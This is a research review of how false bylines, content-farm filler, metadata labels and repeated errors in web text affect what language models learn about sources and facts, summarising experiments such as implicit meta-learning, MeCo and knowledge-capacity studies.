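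Articles with false bylines can still contain genuine material. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* reports that an automated site called The Wire by Acutus emailed real people under fake reporters' names to ask for quotations. A detector classified 69% of the site's 94 articles as entirely machine-generated. If a real person answered, the quotation could be accurate despite the fake reporter. Deleting the article to avoid training a model on its false byline would also remove that quotation.

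Wrong dates could confuse a model about when something was true. If a farm reprints a 2019 article about tax rates with a 2026 date, the model gets evidence that the old rates still applied in 2026. If a farm backdates chatbot prose from 2026 to 2021, that prose would appear to be typical of 2021. Both errors require the model to see the date during training, either in the page's text or because the dataset builder added it.

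### The few direct tests

The closest test of these effects used fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training that follows pretraining. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska et al., 2026) examined four models, with a separate version of each trained on each of five unrelated topics. Claude Sonnet had written the training documents and kept inventing the same expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, who was a cake researcher in one set and an archaeological chemist in another.

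The researchers compared each fine-tuned model with the original and exaggerated the difference, so that words fine-tuning had made more likely became even more likely. They generated 200 texts per topic this way and counted how many named Dr Rodriguez.

| Topic | Training documents that name her | Generated texts that name her |
|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | 56.0% | 48.0% |
| Code comments | 52.9% | 35.5% |
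| Roman concrete | 43.2% | 13.5% |
| Kansas abortion vote | 24.6% | 25.0% |
| Cake baking | 0.5% | 49.0% |

A model can clearly learn an invented expert from its training documents and reproduce it. It can also reproduce other patterns from the program that wrote the documents, since the figure 47% also kept appearing in texts on three unrelated topics. But the exaggeration makes the effect look stronger than it would in normal use. With ordinary sampling, the largest model's output revealed much less of its training data.

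The cake result is odd, because almost none of those documents mentioned Dr Rodriguez. The original models may have already learned to associate her name with this kind of machine-written text, and the extra training may have made that association show in their output. That would be an effect of pretraining, but the experiment did not test this.

Pretraining on a web crawl also gives a model much weaker exposure to any one fake author. In four of these five sets, about a quarter or more of the documents named the same invented expert, whereas a single fake author appears in only a tiny fraction of a crawl. No one seems to have published an experiment comparing two otherwise identical models pretrained on the same pages, one with true bylines and one with false ones. The claim that fake authors distort what a pretrained model learns about authorship is therefore plausible but largely untested.

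## How models learn which sources to believe

A false byline does more damage if a model learns more from the kind of author the byline names. The pretraining objective doesn't require a model to favor some sources, but doing so can help it predict text. Facts from a Wikipedia article appear on many other pages, so a model that has stored them predicts those pages better. Storing the claims in an anonymous forum post helps much less. A model could therefore come to learn more from text that looks like Wikipedia, even if nobody has labeled either source as reliable.

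### An experiment with random tags

Krasheninnikov et al. (2024) tested this idea with made-up sources in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They gave each of 4,000 famous people a random alias, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. A definition such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" connects the alias to the name, and the first string, "qwerty", is a tag that stands for the source of the statement. The experiment had a reliable tag and an unreliable one, both random strings that meant nothing to the model beforehand.

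In the first stage, the researchers fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on definitions of the aliases and on questions and answers that used only the aliases. Definitions tagged as reliable always agreed with the answers, while those tagged as unreliable never did. For example, a reliable definition might identify "xyz" as Cleopatra, and the answer to "What did xyz do?" would be "Queen". An unreliable definition might identify "abc" as Socrates, while the answers described someone who had lived in the UK. Definitions and questions were separate training examples, so the model could connect them only through what it had stored.

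In the second stage, the researchers trained the same model on definitions alone, with new people and new aliases. Some definitions had the reliable tag and some had the unreliable one, but this time all of them were true, so nothing in this stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. Afterward, the model still answered questions about the new people better if their definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but held up over 20 runs with different random strings. It was larger when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias.

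The model learned to predict the wording of both kinds of definition equally well, but the tags changed how much a definition affected its answers to other questions, which is what "absorbing" a statement means here. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the effect *implicit meta-learning*, because ordinary training changed what the model would learn from later training without being designed to. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) credits a 2023 paper by Berglund and colleagues with a similar finding, and describes the effect as a kind of inference in which the rest of the training data supports or undermines the hypothesis that a source is reliable.

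The effect first became noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters and grew with size. One reason is that a model has to know that Socrates didn't live in the UK before it can learn that a definition is wrong. A simpler version of the experiment used integers in place of people, so it needed no outside knowledge. A tiny model trained from scratch, with 19 million parameters outside its vocabulary tables, showed a weak effect in that version. Larger models may therefore show more of the effect mainly because they know more facts they can use to spot a bad source. However, the effect weakened when the researchers used larger batches, meaning more examples for each update, and pretraining uses very large batches.

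Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tested whether the model recalls a statement's source when it answers a question. They trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activations, but it failed with the standard word order. This suggests that the tag affects how the model stores a statement, and that the model doesn't look up the source later. If pretraining works the same way, a false claim learned from a respected-looking page would be hard to discount afterward, because nothing would connect it to that page. The evidence is limited because the classifier succeeded when the alias came before the tag.

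The cause may be the direction of the parameter updates. After the first stage, updates from definitions with the reliable tag pointed in directions more similar to those of updates from the matching questions, so learning such a definition would also improve the answers. The researchers weren't certain why the first stage has this effect.

The reliable tag did not always produce the best results. The second stage also included true definitions with a third tag, which the model had never trained on. When asked directly for the names behind the aliases, the model did better on these definitions than on those with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues couldn't explain this, although the reliable tag did better when they combined both stages into one. A content farm's new domain therefore may not start at a disadvantage to an established one.

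### What imitators do to a useful cue

In another version of the experiment, the reliable tag marked true definitions only a fraction α of the time, and the unreliable tag marked false ones equally often. The difference between the tags' effects shrank as α fell, and disappeared at α = 0.5, where the tags carried no information. At α = 0.95, the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable tag, even though its training included questions that showed which definitions were true.

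The study did not include web pages, but its result suggests that content farms could weaken a useful cue. Suppose that pages with a doctor's byline are right 95% of the time. Farms then publish an equal number of pages with invented doctors, and those pages are right 50% of the time. Pages with a doctor's byline are now right (95% + 50%)/2, or 72.5%, of the time, so the byline should have less influence on what a model absorbs. Real doctors' pages would lose influence too, because they carry the same cue.

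The loss is larger than it appears from the percentages. For a yes-or-no claim with no other evidence, a source that is right 95% of the time gives odds of 19 to 1 in favor of what it says. At 72.5%, the odds are only 2.6 to 1. Multiplying the odds for three independent pages gives about 18 to 1, so a careful reader would need three such pages to get roughly the evidence that one page used to provide.

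| Imitators for each genuine page | Pages with the cue that are right | Odds from one page | Independent pages needed to match one original page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 19 to 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 72.5% | 2.6 to 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 61.3% | 1.6 to 1 | 6.4 |
| 9 | 54.5% | 1.2 to 1 | 16 |

These figures describe ideal reasoning, and the experiment shows only that models shift in the same direction. The experiment also changed both tags together, so it did not compare a source that is right 95% of the time with one that is right half the time. In the main version, the unreliable tag was always wrong, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that the model could have learned to read it as "this statement is false". A farm that copies some true articles and invents others does not give as clear a signal.

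Imitators do less harm if other features distinguish them from the sources they imitate. If fake doctors all write in the same style or appear on the same hosts, a model could learn to discount text that claims to be by a doctor and has those features, while still learning from genuine doctors. This gets harder as content farms buy established domains and get better at copying how genuine doctors write.

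A more basic problem is that "reliable" in this experiment means "consistent with the rest of the training data", and what is consistent isn't always true. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that common misunderstandings or conspiracy theories could make a bad source look reliable. The same could happen if one operator runs dozens of sites that repeat each other's claims in different words, because each site would help the model predict the others.

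### Training with the address before the text

Most pretraining text lacks a visible label for its source. Metadata conditioning adds one before the text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version called MeCo. For the first 90% of training, each document comes after a line giving its host, such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org". The model can use this line as context but isn't trained to predict it. The last 10% of training leaves the line out, because people who use the finished model won't normally supply one.

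The last phase of MeCo, which trains the model without addresses, is essential. When Gao and colleagues tested models without addresses, one that had trained with them throughout averaged only 50.3%, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training and 56.7% for MeCo with the last phase included. These models had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 160 billion tokens. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so MeCo used a third less data. MeCo also helped at three other sizes, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, and on two other web collections.

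The saving is uncertain because each result comes from a single run. The gain over ordinary training with the same data was one percentage point across ten tests, and about half of it came from OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, where the score rose by 5.2 points. Scores fell on three of the other tests. The model was also no better at predicting unseen text, with a perplexity of 13.3 compared with 13.2 for ordinary training.

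Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared different labels for training text. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that a classifier selected for educational value. They put a label before 90% of the text and mixed in the unlabeled 10% throughout training. With full page addresses as labels, the model needed only 60 billion tokens to match training without labels on 100 billion. Quality scores and categories of topic and format did not reduce the number of tokens needed.

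The team's follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), found that quality scores can help if they are fine enough. FineWeb-Edu's scores run from 0 to 5, but the collection keeps only pages that round to 3 or more, so the rounded label in the first experiment had just three possible values. That experiment had therefore shown only that very coarse quality labels don't help. In the follow-up, models trained with scores that kept a decimal place also matched ordinary training after 60 billion tokens. Models trained with more detailed topic labels, which a language model wrote freely for each page, did so after 80 billion.

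| Label before the text | Study | Average on nine tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | Both | 46.7% |
| Full address | Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi | 47.8% |
| Rounded quality score | Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi | 46.6% |
| Category of topic and format | Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi | 46.7% |
| Full address and rounded quality score | Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi | 46.1% |
| MeCo's schedule | Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi | 46.7% |
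| Detailed quality score | *Beyond URLs* | 47.3% |
| Detailed topic and format | *Beyond URLs* | 47.3% |
| Host only | *Beyond URLs* | 47.2% |
| Rest of the address only | *Beyond URLs* | 46.9% |

The MeCo row records a failed replication, in which the method did no better than ordinary training. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi suggest that differences in the data, models or testing software may explain the result. Web addresses helped in both laboratories, but it is unclear how much training a developer would save with a different dataset.

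The last two rows show that the benefit comes from more than knowing the source. The part of an address after the host often summarizes the page, as in "how-to-remove-candle-wax", and the model can use it to guess the topic. The full address did better than either part alone, so a model seems to benefit from knowing both a page's source and its topic.

Developers now use such labels to train large models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an open model, describes putting labels for content type, language, domain and source before each text. At first the model also learns to predict these labels, and later it only uses them as context. Gao and colleagues had found that training a model to predict the labels slightly lowered its scores.

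### Does the name matter, or only the grouping?

An address could help a model because it identifies the kind of source a page comes from, or merely because it shows which pages belong together. Gao and colleagues tested this by replacing each host with a random string, so all Wikipedia pages shared a string that didn't identify them as coming from an encyclopedia. The average score was 56.7%, the same as with real addresses. Marking which pages came from the same place was therefore enough to get the same average score, even when the names were meaningless.

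A model may still learn which sources are reliable when random strings replace their names. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also used random strings, and their model learned from experience which one to favor. A MeCo model could likewise learn to favor the string for Wikipedia. Gao and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The model may give priority to useful sources, as an earlier experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li suggests, or it may organize what it learns better without rating any source.

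Other results favor better organization as the explanation. Short topic labels written by a language model, such as "technology leader biography", scored 56.6%, almost as high as real addresses, even though they reveal little about who published a page. Address endings alone, such as "org", scored only 56.2%, probably because they group millions of unrelated pages together. But differences of half a point in single runs are weak evidence. None of these studies checked whether a model absorbs more new facts from accurate hosts than from inaccurate ones, which would be a better test.

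The meaning of an address matters once a model has learned it. Gao and colleagues placed different web addresses before test questions and gave their MeCo model no worked examples. On a test of common sense, the model scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% after the address of a trivia site, factmonster.com, and 53.6% after that of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. Adding an invented address suited to each test, such as www.factquizmaster.com, raised the average across ten tests from 56.7% to 57.2%.

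An invented site has no pages from which the model could have learned to trust it, so the model must have been responding to the words in the name. A content farm might benefit too by registering a domain that sounds like a medical institute. If so, builders who use metadata conditioning could replace hosts with random strings, which did not lower benchmark scores and would remove any advantage from a respectable-sounding name. However, they could then no longer steer the model with real addresses. Random strings also wouldn't help with a site that has changed hands, like Space Daily.

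### When labels make a model worse

A model that always sees a label in training may get less practice at working without one. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues studied this in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), using artificial sentences. Each sentence came from one of 32 grammars, defined by five two-way choices. During training, half the sentences had labels that revealed one, three or all five of the choices. They then gave each model the beginning of a sentence without labels and measured how often the completed sentence was grammatical.

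| Choices that the labels revealed in training | Prompt of 5 tokens | Prompt of 10 tokens | Prompt of 25 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% |
| All five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% |

With short prompts, detailed labels were disastrous. With longer prompts, models that had trained with labels did about as well as the others or better. Higuchi and colleagues explain this by splitting the task in two. If x is the prompt, y is the continuation and j is the missing label, then

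p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, j) × p(j | x)

where the sum covers every possible label. The model has to guess which label fits the prompt, the p(j | x) part, and then continue the text accordingly. Training with labels makes the second task easier to learn but gives less practice at the first. A long prompt makes the label easy to guess, so the lack of practice hardly matters.

The results on web text fit this explanation, though the effects are much milder. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi found a gain from training with web addresses only when the prompt included five worked examples. With no examples, the model trained with addresses scored about the same as the ordinary model (46.9% versus 46.7%).

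A model trained with page addresses might be worse at recognizing a content farm page from a sentence or two, but it may be better when given more text. *Beyond URLs* trained small classifiers on models' internal activations, usually after 100 tokens of a document. The classifiers were better at predicting a document's quality score, and which of 13 *Guardian* writers had written an article, when the models had been trained with addresses. Those were real writers with consistent styles, so the test doesn't show whether such a model could spot a false byline.

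Models can also pick up signs of quality without any informative label. *Beyond URLs* describes a model that had the same five meaningless tokens before most of its training text. The model learned to attend to those tokens differently in good and bad documents, and its average score rose to 47.1%. So removing all addresses and bylines from the training data wouldn't stop a model from treating pages differently.

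### How finished models treat sources in a prompt

Most research on how language models judge sources tests finished chatbots by putting conflicting documents in the prompt. In *Whose Facts Win?*, for example, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each prompt contained two tables that described the same fictional person, building or other subject but disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth. They measured how much the probability of each answer changed when they attributed the tables to different sources.

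All 13 models favored information with a named source over information without one. Overall, they favored government agencies most, then newspapers, with private individuals and social media users last. Eleven models favored both government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. All 13 also favored newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers.

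Schuster and colleagues invented every source in their study. Their newspapers combined a fictional town with a common title like "The Herald", so the models were responding to the type of name rather than to any paper's record. An operator who gives a content farm a name like Ohio Pulse might get the same advantage.

Repetition could reverse the preference. When the same table from a social media user appeared twice, every model favored it over the government's version, an average shift of about 30 percentage points compared with showing it once. The shift was 34 points when the two copies came from different users, but only 6 points when the researchers put both users' names on a single copy. The models responded mainly to the repeated text and hardly at all to the number of people who agreed. A search tool that retrieves three scraped copies of one article could give a false claim the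 same boost.

Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained one small model to give the same answers with and without repetition, and also prompted it to consider credibility. In one comparison, the combination removed 79% of the repetition effect and kept 73% of the original preference for the government source.

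Models can also fail to use what they have learned about sources. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) used GPT-4o to write documents in the style of sources such as Encyclopaedia Britannica, Reddit and a fan fiction site, each with a matching web address. It then prompted models to ignore untrustworthy sources in three tasks. In the first, only an unreliable document contained the answer, so the right response was "I don't know". In the second, a reliable and an unreliable document contradicted each other. In the third, models had to write a factual summary based on both kinds of document.

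| Task, with fan fiction as the unreliable source | GPT-4o errors | Gemini 2.5 Pro errors | o3 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to answer from fan fiction alone | 99.8% | 71.3% | 99.8% |
| Choose Britannica when the two disagree | 24.3% | 6.7% | 2.8% |
| Keep fan fiction out of a summary | 29.5% | 6.7% | 48.7% |

OpenAI's o3 almost always chose Britannica when the documents disagreed, so it could tell the sources apart. But it nearly always repeated the fan fiction's answer when no better source was available. When asked, the models could also say which sources were more trustworthy. In one case, Gemini noted that fan fiction isn't factual and then included a grant program from the story in its summary. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, Learn2Discern, that measures misjudging a source separately from failing to use a correct judgment.

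The models in the SMeL Test date from 2025 or earlier, but later work also finds uneven results. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gave models wrong hints from a source that the prompt described as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Gemma followed the hints 1.3% of the time when the stated reliability was 20%, and 58.6% of the time when it was 90%. GPT-5.4's rate changed relatively little, and Qwen3-32B followed the hints at similar rates whatever the stated reliability. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), Gemma and Qwen models shifted toward a source's answer even when the prompt gave its reliability as 0%. An answer from a source that is always wrong should seem less likely, so the models may have favored it just because the prompt mentioned it.

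All of this evidence about pretraining is indirect. The models in Schuster and colleagues' study had been trained to follow instructions after pretraining, which could have created or changed their preferences. Reading a document in a prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so a model could prefer government sources in a prompt without having learned more from government pages during pretraining. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues put the definitions in the same prompt as the questions, the model learned to use the ones with the reliable tag, but implicit meta-learning did not occur.

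Even if the preferences come from pretraining, a model could have learned them from what people write about sources. Many pages describe official statistics as dependable and social media rumors as doubtful. A model could learn to repeat that judgment without learning how often either kind of source is right. Schuster and colleagues assume that the preferences reflect human judgments in the training data, but they didn't test this.

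Sources are also much easier to recognize in prompts than in pretraining data. Each document in Schuster and colleagues' study and in the SMeL Test had a clear source label, whereas most pretraining text has none. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest that models must therefore learn to tell sources apart mainly by style, which a language model can easily imitate. They propose metadata conditioning as a possible remedy, but the models they tested can't show whether it would work.

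## How filler and repetition affect the facts a model stores

Filler can damage a model's knowledge even if the model never learns which sources to trust. It can crowd out training on true facts, so the model learns fewer of them. It can also repeat a false claim so often that the model learns it. The evidence on these two harms comes from quite different experiments.

### True facts in a mix full of junk

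In the best-known experiment on crowding out, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024, *Physics of Language Models*) generated short biographies of invented people, giving each person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They drew these details at random, so they could calculate how much information a model had to store. A birth city drawn from a list of 200 carries log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. A whole biography carries about 48 bits, not counting the name.

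"Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3, Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws" counts each appearance of a fact in training as one exposure, whatever the wording. Models built like GPT-2 stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit per parameter after 100.

Allen-Zhu and Li filled seven eighths of the training tokens with junk: biographies of 100 million other people, hardly any of whom appeared often enough for a model to learn about them. Training ran eight times as long, so the models still saw each useful fact 100 times. Even so, they stored up to 20 times less useful information than they did without the junk. A 20-fold drop would take a model with 100 million parameters from roughly two million biographies to a hundred thousand.

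| Exposures to each useful fact | Other seven eighths of the tokens | Useful information stored, compared with 100 exposures and no junk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Random junk | 5% |
| 300 | Random junk | 33% |
| 600 | Random junk | 67% |
| 1,000 | Random junk | 77% |
| 100 | Highly repetitive junk | 100% |
| 100 | Random junk, with a marker on useful text | 50% |
| 300 | Random junk, with a marker on useful text | 100% |

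More training repaired much of the damage, but the 77% figure overstates the recovery because it compares 1,000 exposures with junk to only 100 exposures without it. With 1,000 exposures and no junk, the model stored about 2 bits per parameter, so the loss at equal exposures is about 2.6-fold. The 1,000-exposure run with junk also took 80 times as long as the 100-exposure run without it.

The marker was a single special token at the start of every useful biography. It cut the loss at 100 exposures from 20-fold to 2-fold, even though the model was given no explanation of the token. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a web address could have the same effect. In experiments on metadata conditioning, real addresses have helped much less, raising benchmark scores by about one percentage point. One likely reason is that the useful and junk biographies looked identical apart from the names, so the marker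 was the only clue, whereas an encyclopedia article and a page of casino advertisements look different even without a label.

### A later test with real web text

Random biographies are an unrealistic substitute for the junk found on the web. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) still used invented biographies as the useful facts but mixed them with real pages from FineWeb-Edu. They found a sharp threshold in the share of tokens that the biographies had to make up. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when these made up 25% of the tokens or less, and began to learn them steadily only above 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on four times as many biographies, stayed near zero accuracy at 30% and reached about 80% at 40%.

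Longer training didn't help below the threshold. With biographies at 20% of the tokens, Gu and colleagues trained the smaller model until each biography had appeared about 3,000 times, and its accuracy was still near zero. This result is much worse than the recovery Allen-Zhu and Li found.

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold as competition for limited space in the model. Suppose that a model with capacity M has a loss on web text of C + A/M^α, where a lower loss means better predictions. Using one more bit of capacity for web text lowers that loss by about

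αA / M^(α+1)

Using the same bit for a fact that appears with frequency f lowers the loss by about f. A model that makes the best use of its capacity should therefore store the fact only if f is larger than the expression above. Larger models can store rarer facts, because each extra bit improves their predictions of web text less than it would in a smaller model.

The minimum frequency at which a model could learn a fact was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.15, roughly matching the theory's prediction of 1.28. At the measured rate, a model with ten times as many parameters can learn facts that are 14 times rarer. Gu and colleagues found a similar pattern in three families of released models, using Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how common each fact was.

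The theory also led them to try an odd remedy, discarding useful text. Their 410-million-parameter model learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies. When they discarded a random half and showed the rest more often, accuracy rose to 37%. Keeping 56% raised accuracy to 40%, but keeping 62.5% put every biography below the threshold again, and accuracy fell to near zero.

Real facts vary in how hard they are to learn, so a real collection of facts should show no such abrupt change. A single fact can still be too rare for a small model to store at all, which may be true of the rules of a local sports league on a site with two incoming links.

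### Which filler does the damage

Filler may hurt in two ways, by slowing the learning of useful facts and by taking up capacity with facts nobody needs. The second applies only when filler contains something worth storing. A page of random keywords offers a model almost nothing to learn, so an ideal model would spend no capacity on it. Allen-Zhu and Li's random junk was also close to unlearnable, but it still did a lot of damage. That damage shrank as training continued, so their results look more like slow learning than competition for capacity.

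Allen-Zhu and Li tested highly repetitive junk made up of constantly reworded biographies of just 1,000 people. Models trained with this junk learned the useful facts as well as they had without it. Facts about 1,000 people take up very little of a model's capacity, and once the model has stored them, it has nothing more to learn from the junk.

Content farms publish both kinds of filler. An article on candle wax that repeats hundreds of others resembles the harmless kind, while pages of product codes, or template pages that differ only in their numbers, resemble the harmful kind. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the web's filler falls into each group.

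However, Chudnovsky and colleagues found that repeated documents can harm a model, and did the most damage at a moderate number of repeats. In a run with 200,000 useful biographies, each of Allen-Zhu and Li's 1,000 junk people would appear about 140,000 times, far above the moderate range. The two studies also differ in what they repeated and measured. Chudnovsky and colleagues repeated exact documents and tested how well the model predicted other text.

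The number of repeats that does the most harm falls as models grow, from about 1,400 for a model with 34 million parameters to 155 for one with 344 million. If the trend continued, it would be about eight for a model with 7 billion parameters, although Chudnovsky and colleagues warn against using the formula for exact predictions at large sizes. Clusters of eight repeats are easy to find on the web, and deduplication misses many of them when the wording varies.

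A capable model may also treat pages as repeats when deduplication software doesn't. Kazdan and colleagues measured how close in meaning each document in FineWeb-Edu was to its nearest neighbor. Close neighbors were much more common in large samples than the trend in small samples had predicted. The same thing happened at about a tenth of the size in a collection written entirely by a language model. Drawing training text from a limited pool of documents also hurt larger models more than small ones. A larger model may therefore benefit less than a smaller one from a hundred rewrites of the same article, even though Mohri and colleagues found that larger models tolerate junk better in other respects.

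### Frequency predicts recall

Both biography experiments imply that a model should still store frequent facts despite filler, but store rare ones less well. Studies of more realistic models also find that frequency matters a great deal.

In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained eight models with 172 to 432 million parameters on English Wikipedia. They counted how many sentences mentioned both the subject and the object of a fact, such as "Germany" and "Berlin", then tested the models with multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was between 79% and 89% for facts with at least 1,024 such sentences, and between 26% and 33% for rarer facts. The larger models did better on the rare facts but had no consistent advantage on the frequent ones.

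In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested OLMo-7B, an open model whose training data anyone can search, on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. They also counted the training documents that mentioned both halves of each fact. The logarithm of this count had a correlation of 0.93 with the probability of a correct answer. On a logarithmic scale, going from 10 documents to 100 matters as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000, so removing 90 mentions of a rare fact should do far more harm than removing 90 mentions of a common one.

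The correlation is less useful for predicting single facts. In English, the best cutoff was 108 documents, and the rule "the model knows facts above the cutoff" was right 82% of the time. But the model already answered about 80% of the English questions correctly, so predicting that it knows every fact would have been nearly as accurate.

Model size also affects recall. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock et al., 2026) tested how accurately models recalled more than 8,900 scholarly references. Model size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variation across 16 models, and 74% to 94% within a single model family. But *LMEnt* (2025), which tracked facts through pretraining, found that models sometimes forgot facts that had appeared more than 1,000 times and learned others that had appeared ten times or fewer.

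All of these studies are observational. Frequent facts tend to be about famous subjects, and a model can often guess such facts from related information. A count of documents that mention both "Australia" and "Sydney" also does not show whether those documents state that Sydney is the capital.

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which models were trained further on 4,000 sentences about people with competing facts, and only the relative frequency of the facts changed. In all nine combinations of model and random seed, the models moved toward the more frequent pairing. The effect was about ten times as strong in a Ministral model as in a Llama model. Frequency can therefore cause a preference, but the size of the effect varies too much between models for a simple rule.

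### When copies of a mistake outnumber the truth

If frequency helps a model learn true facts, it should also help it learn false ones. Suppose that 40 pages correctly give a bridge's opening year as 1932, while 400 copies of one article give 1931. A model that matched these frequencies exactly would assign 1931 a probability of 400/440, or 91%. If MinHash deduplication left only 50 of the copies, the probability would fall to 50/90, or 56%.

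| Copies of the mistake left | Probability of 1931 | Most probable answer |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 91% | 1931 |
| 50 | 56% | 1931 |
| 40 | 50% | Tie |
| 10 | 20% | 1932 |
| 1 | 2% | 1932 |

Removing 350 copies might not change any answers. A chatbot that always gives the most probable answer says 1931 both before and after the removal. Its answer changes only if deduplication leaves fewer than 40 copies.

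Deduplication could even make the error more likely. The example assumes that people wrote the 40 correct pages independently. If those pages all reprinted the same official notice word for word, deduplication would leave only one. If the farm had reworded its article enough for 50 versions to survive, the probability of 1931 would rise to 50/51, or 98%. This could happen in practice, because honest sites often reprint a notice unchanged, while a farm has a reason to disguise its copies.

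Real models seem to keep both versions of a contradictory fact, though they don't match frequencies exactly. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) continued training four models on biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half of these people had two biographies that disagreed on one detail, such as the person's university. For comparison, the researchers trained a second version of each model without the contradictions.

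They then estimated how certain each model's prediction was at each layer. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, certainty rose steadily in both versions until about layer 40. It then fell in the version with contradictory training, while the other continued to converge on a single answer. All four models showed this late drop in certainty after contradictory training.

Pham and colleagues could often change the answer by copying activity from the version without contradictions into a single layer of the version with them. At the best layer, this worked for 21% to 67% of the invented biographies, depending on the model, but for only 14% to 43% of contradictions about real subjects. The false detail apparently hadn't erased the true one, which is mildly encouraging. A model that has learned 1931 may still contain the correct year, 1932, but nobody has a reliable way to make it output that year.

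### Scattered mistakes and consistent ones

Models often prefer the right answer when their training data contains both right and wrong ones, even though training doesn't reward truth as such. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested when this preference appears, using 5,000 mathematical problems.

Krestnikov trained models from scratch on collections of problems in which each problem appeared with one correct and one incorrect solution, written in the same style. The errors were random in one collection, while in another every incorrect solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule. Krestnikov then measured how the models trained on each collection divided probability between right and wrong solutions.

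The measurement needs some care. Suppose that half the pages give the right answer and the other half spread themselves evenly over ten wrong ones. A model that merely copies these frequencies gives the right answer 50% and each wrong answer 5%. In a one-to-one comparison the right answer always wins, so the model appears to prefer the truth when it is only counting. To avoid this, Krestnikov added up all the wrong answers that the error program could have produced:

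share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ))

In the main experiment, a model that copied frequencies would score 50%.

| Parameters | Share for the correct solution, random errors | Share for the correct solution, one consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the correct solution had a modest advantage over random errors. The usual one-to-one comparison would have given 77.6% for the same models, which greatly exaggerates the effect. Small models assign some probability to strings that never appeared in training, so the smaller models' low scores don't mean that they assigned errors a higher probability than correct solutions. Even a 3.5-million-parameter model trained without errors scored only 64.1% on a related test.

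Against the consistent rule, the right solution had no advantage at any model size. The scores slightly below 50% arose because the false solutions were a little shorter, and models tend to give shorter strings more probability. Models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters showed the same contrast, with the right solution scoring 54% to 57% against random errors and 49% to 51% against a consistent rule. The one exception was a different kind of false rule, which changed only the first multiplication in a calculation. The right solution scored 55.6% against it in the 86-million-parameter model, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this.

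Krestnikov originally expected compression to explain the results. A model can store one false rule compactly but has to memorize random errors one by one, so it might reject whichever set of answers takes more space. In an early experiment, going from one false rule to two raised the right solution's success in one-to-one comparisons from 47% to 79%, which seemed to support the idea. But the wrong answers had only split their probability between them, and the right solution's share hardly changed, going from 47.9% to 47.8%. Making one false rule more and more complicated in a second experiment didn't raise the share either. Krestnikov withdrew the claim that compression had caused the effect, although the paper's title still refers to compression.

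Whether a model could predict the error did make a difference. When a simple feature of the problem determined which wrong answer appeared, the right solution's share fell to between 43% and 45% in the larger models. This drop could reflect lower confidence in the right solution, because it still beat the wrong answer that had appeared in training.

Copied mistakes resemble consistent ones because every copy gives the same wrong answer. If 60 careless writers misdate the bridge independently, they will probably choose many different years, and the correct year, 1932, can remain the most probable answer even if only 40 pages give it. If 60 sites copy one writer's mistake, all 60 give 1931. Language models may produce consistent mistakes even without copying, since they tend to repeat the same invented details, such as the name Dr. Elena Vasquez.

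The resemblance isn't perfect, because a model can apply a false rule learned from one problem to another, but it can learn a wrong date only from pages that give that date. A closer match would be a farm whose pages all follow the same false theory, such as a health site that attributes every illness to one vitamin.

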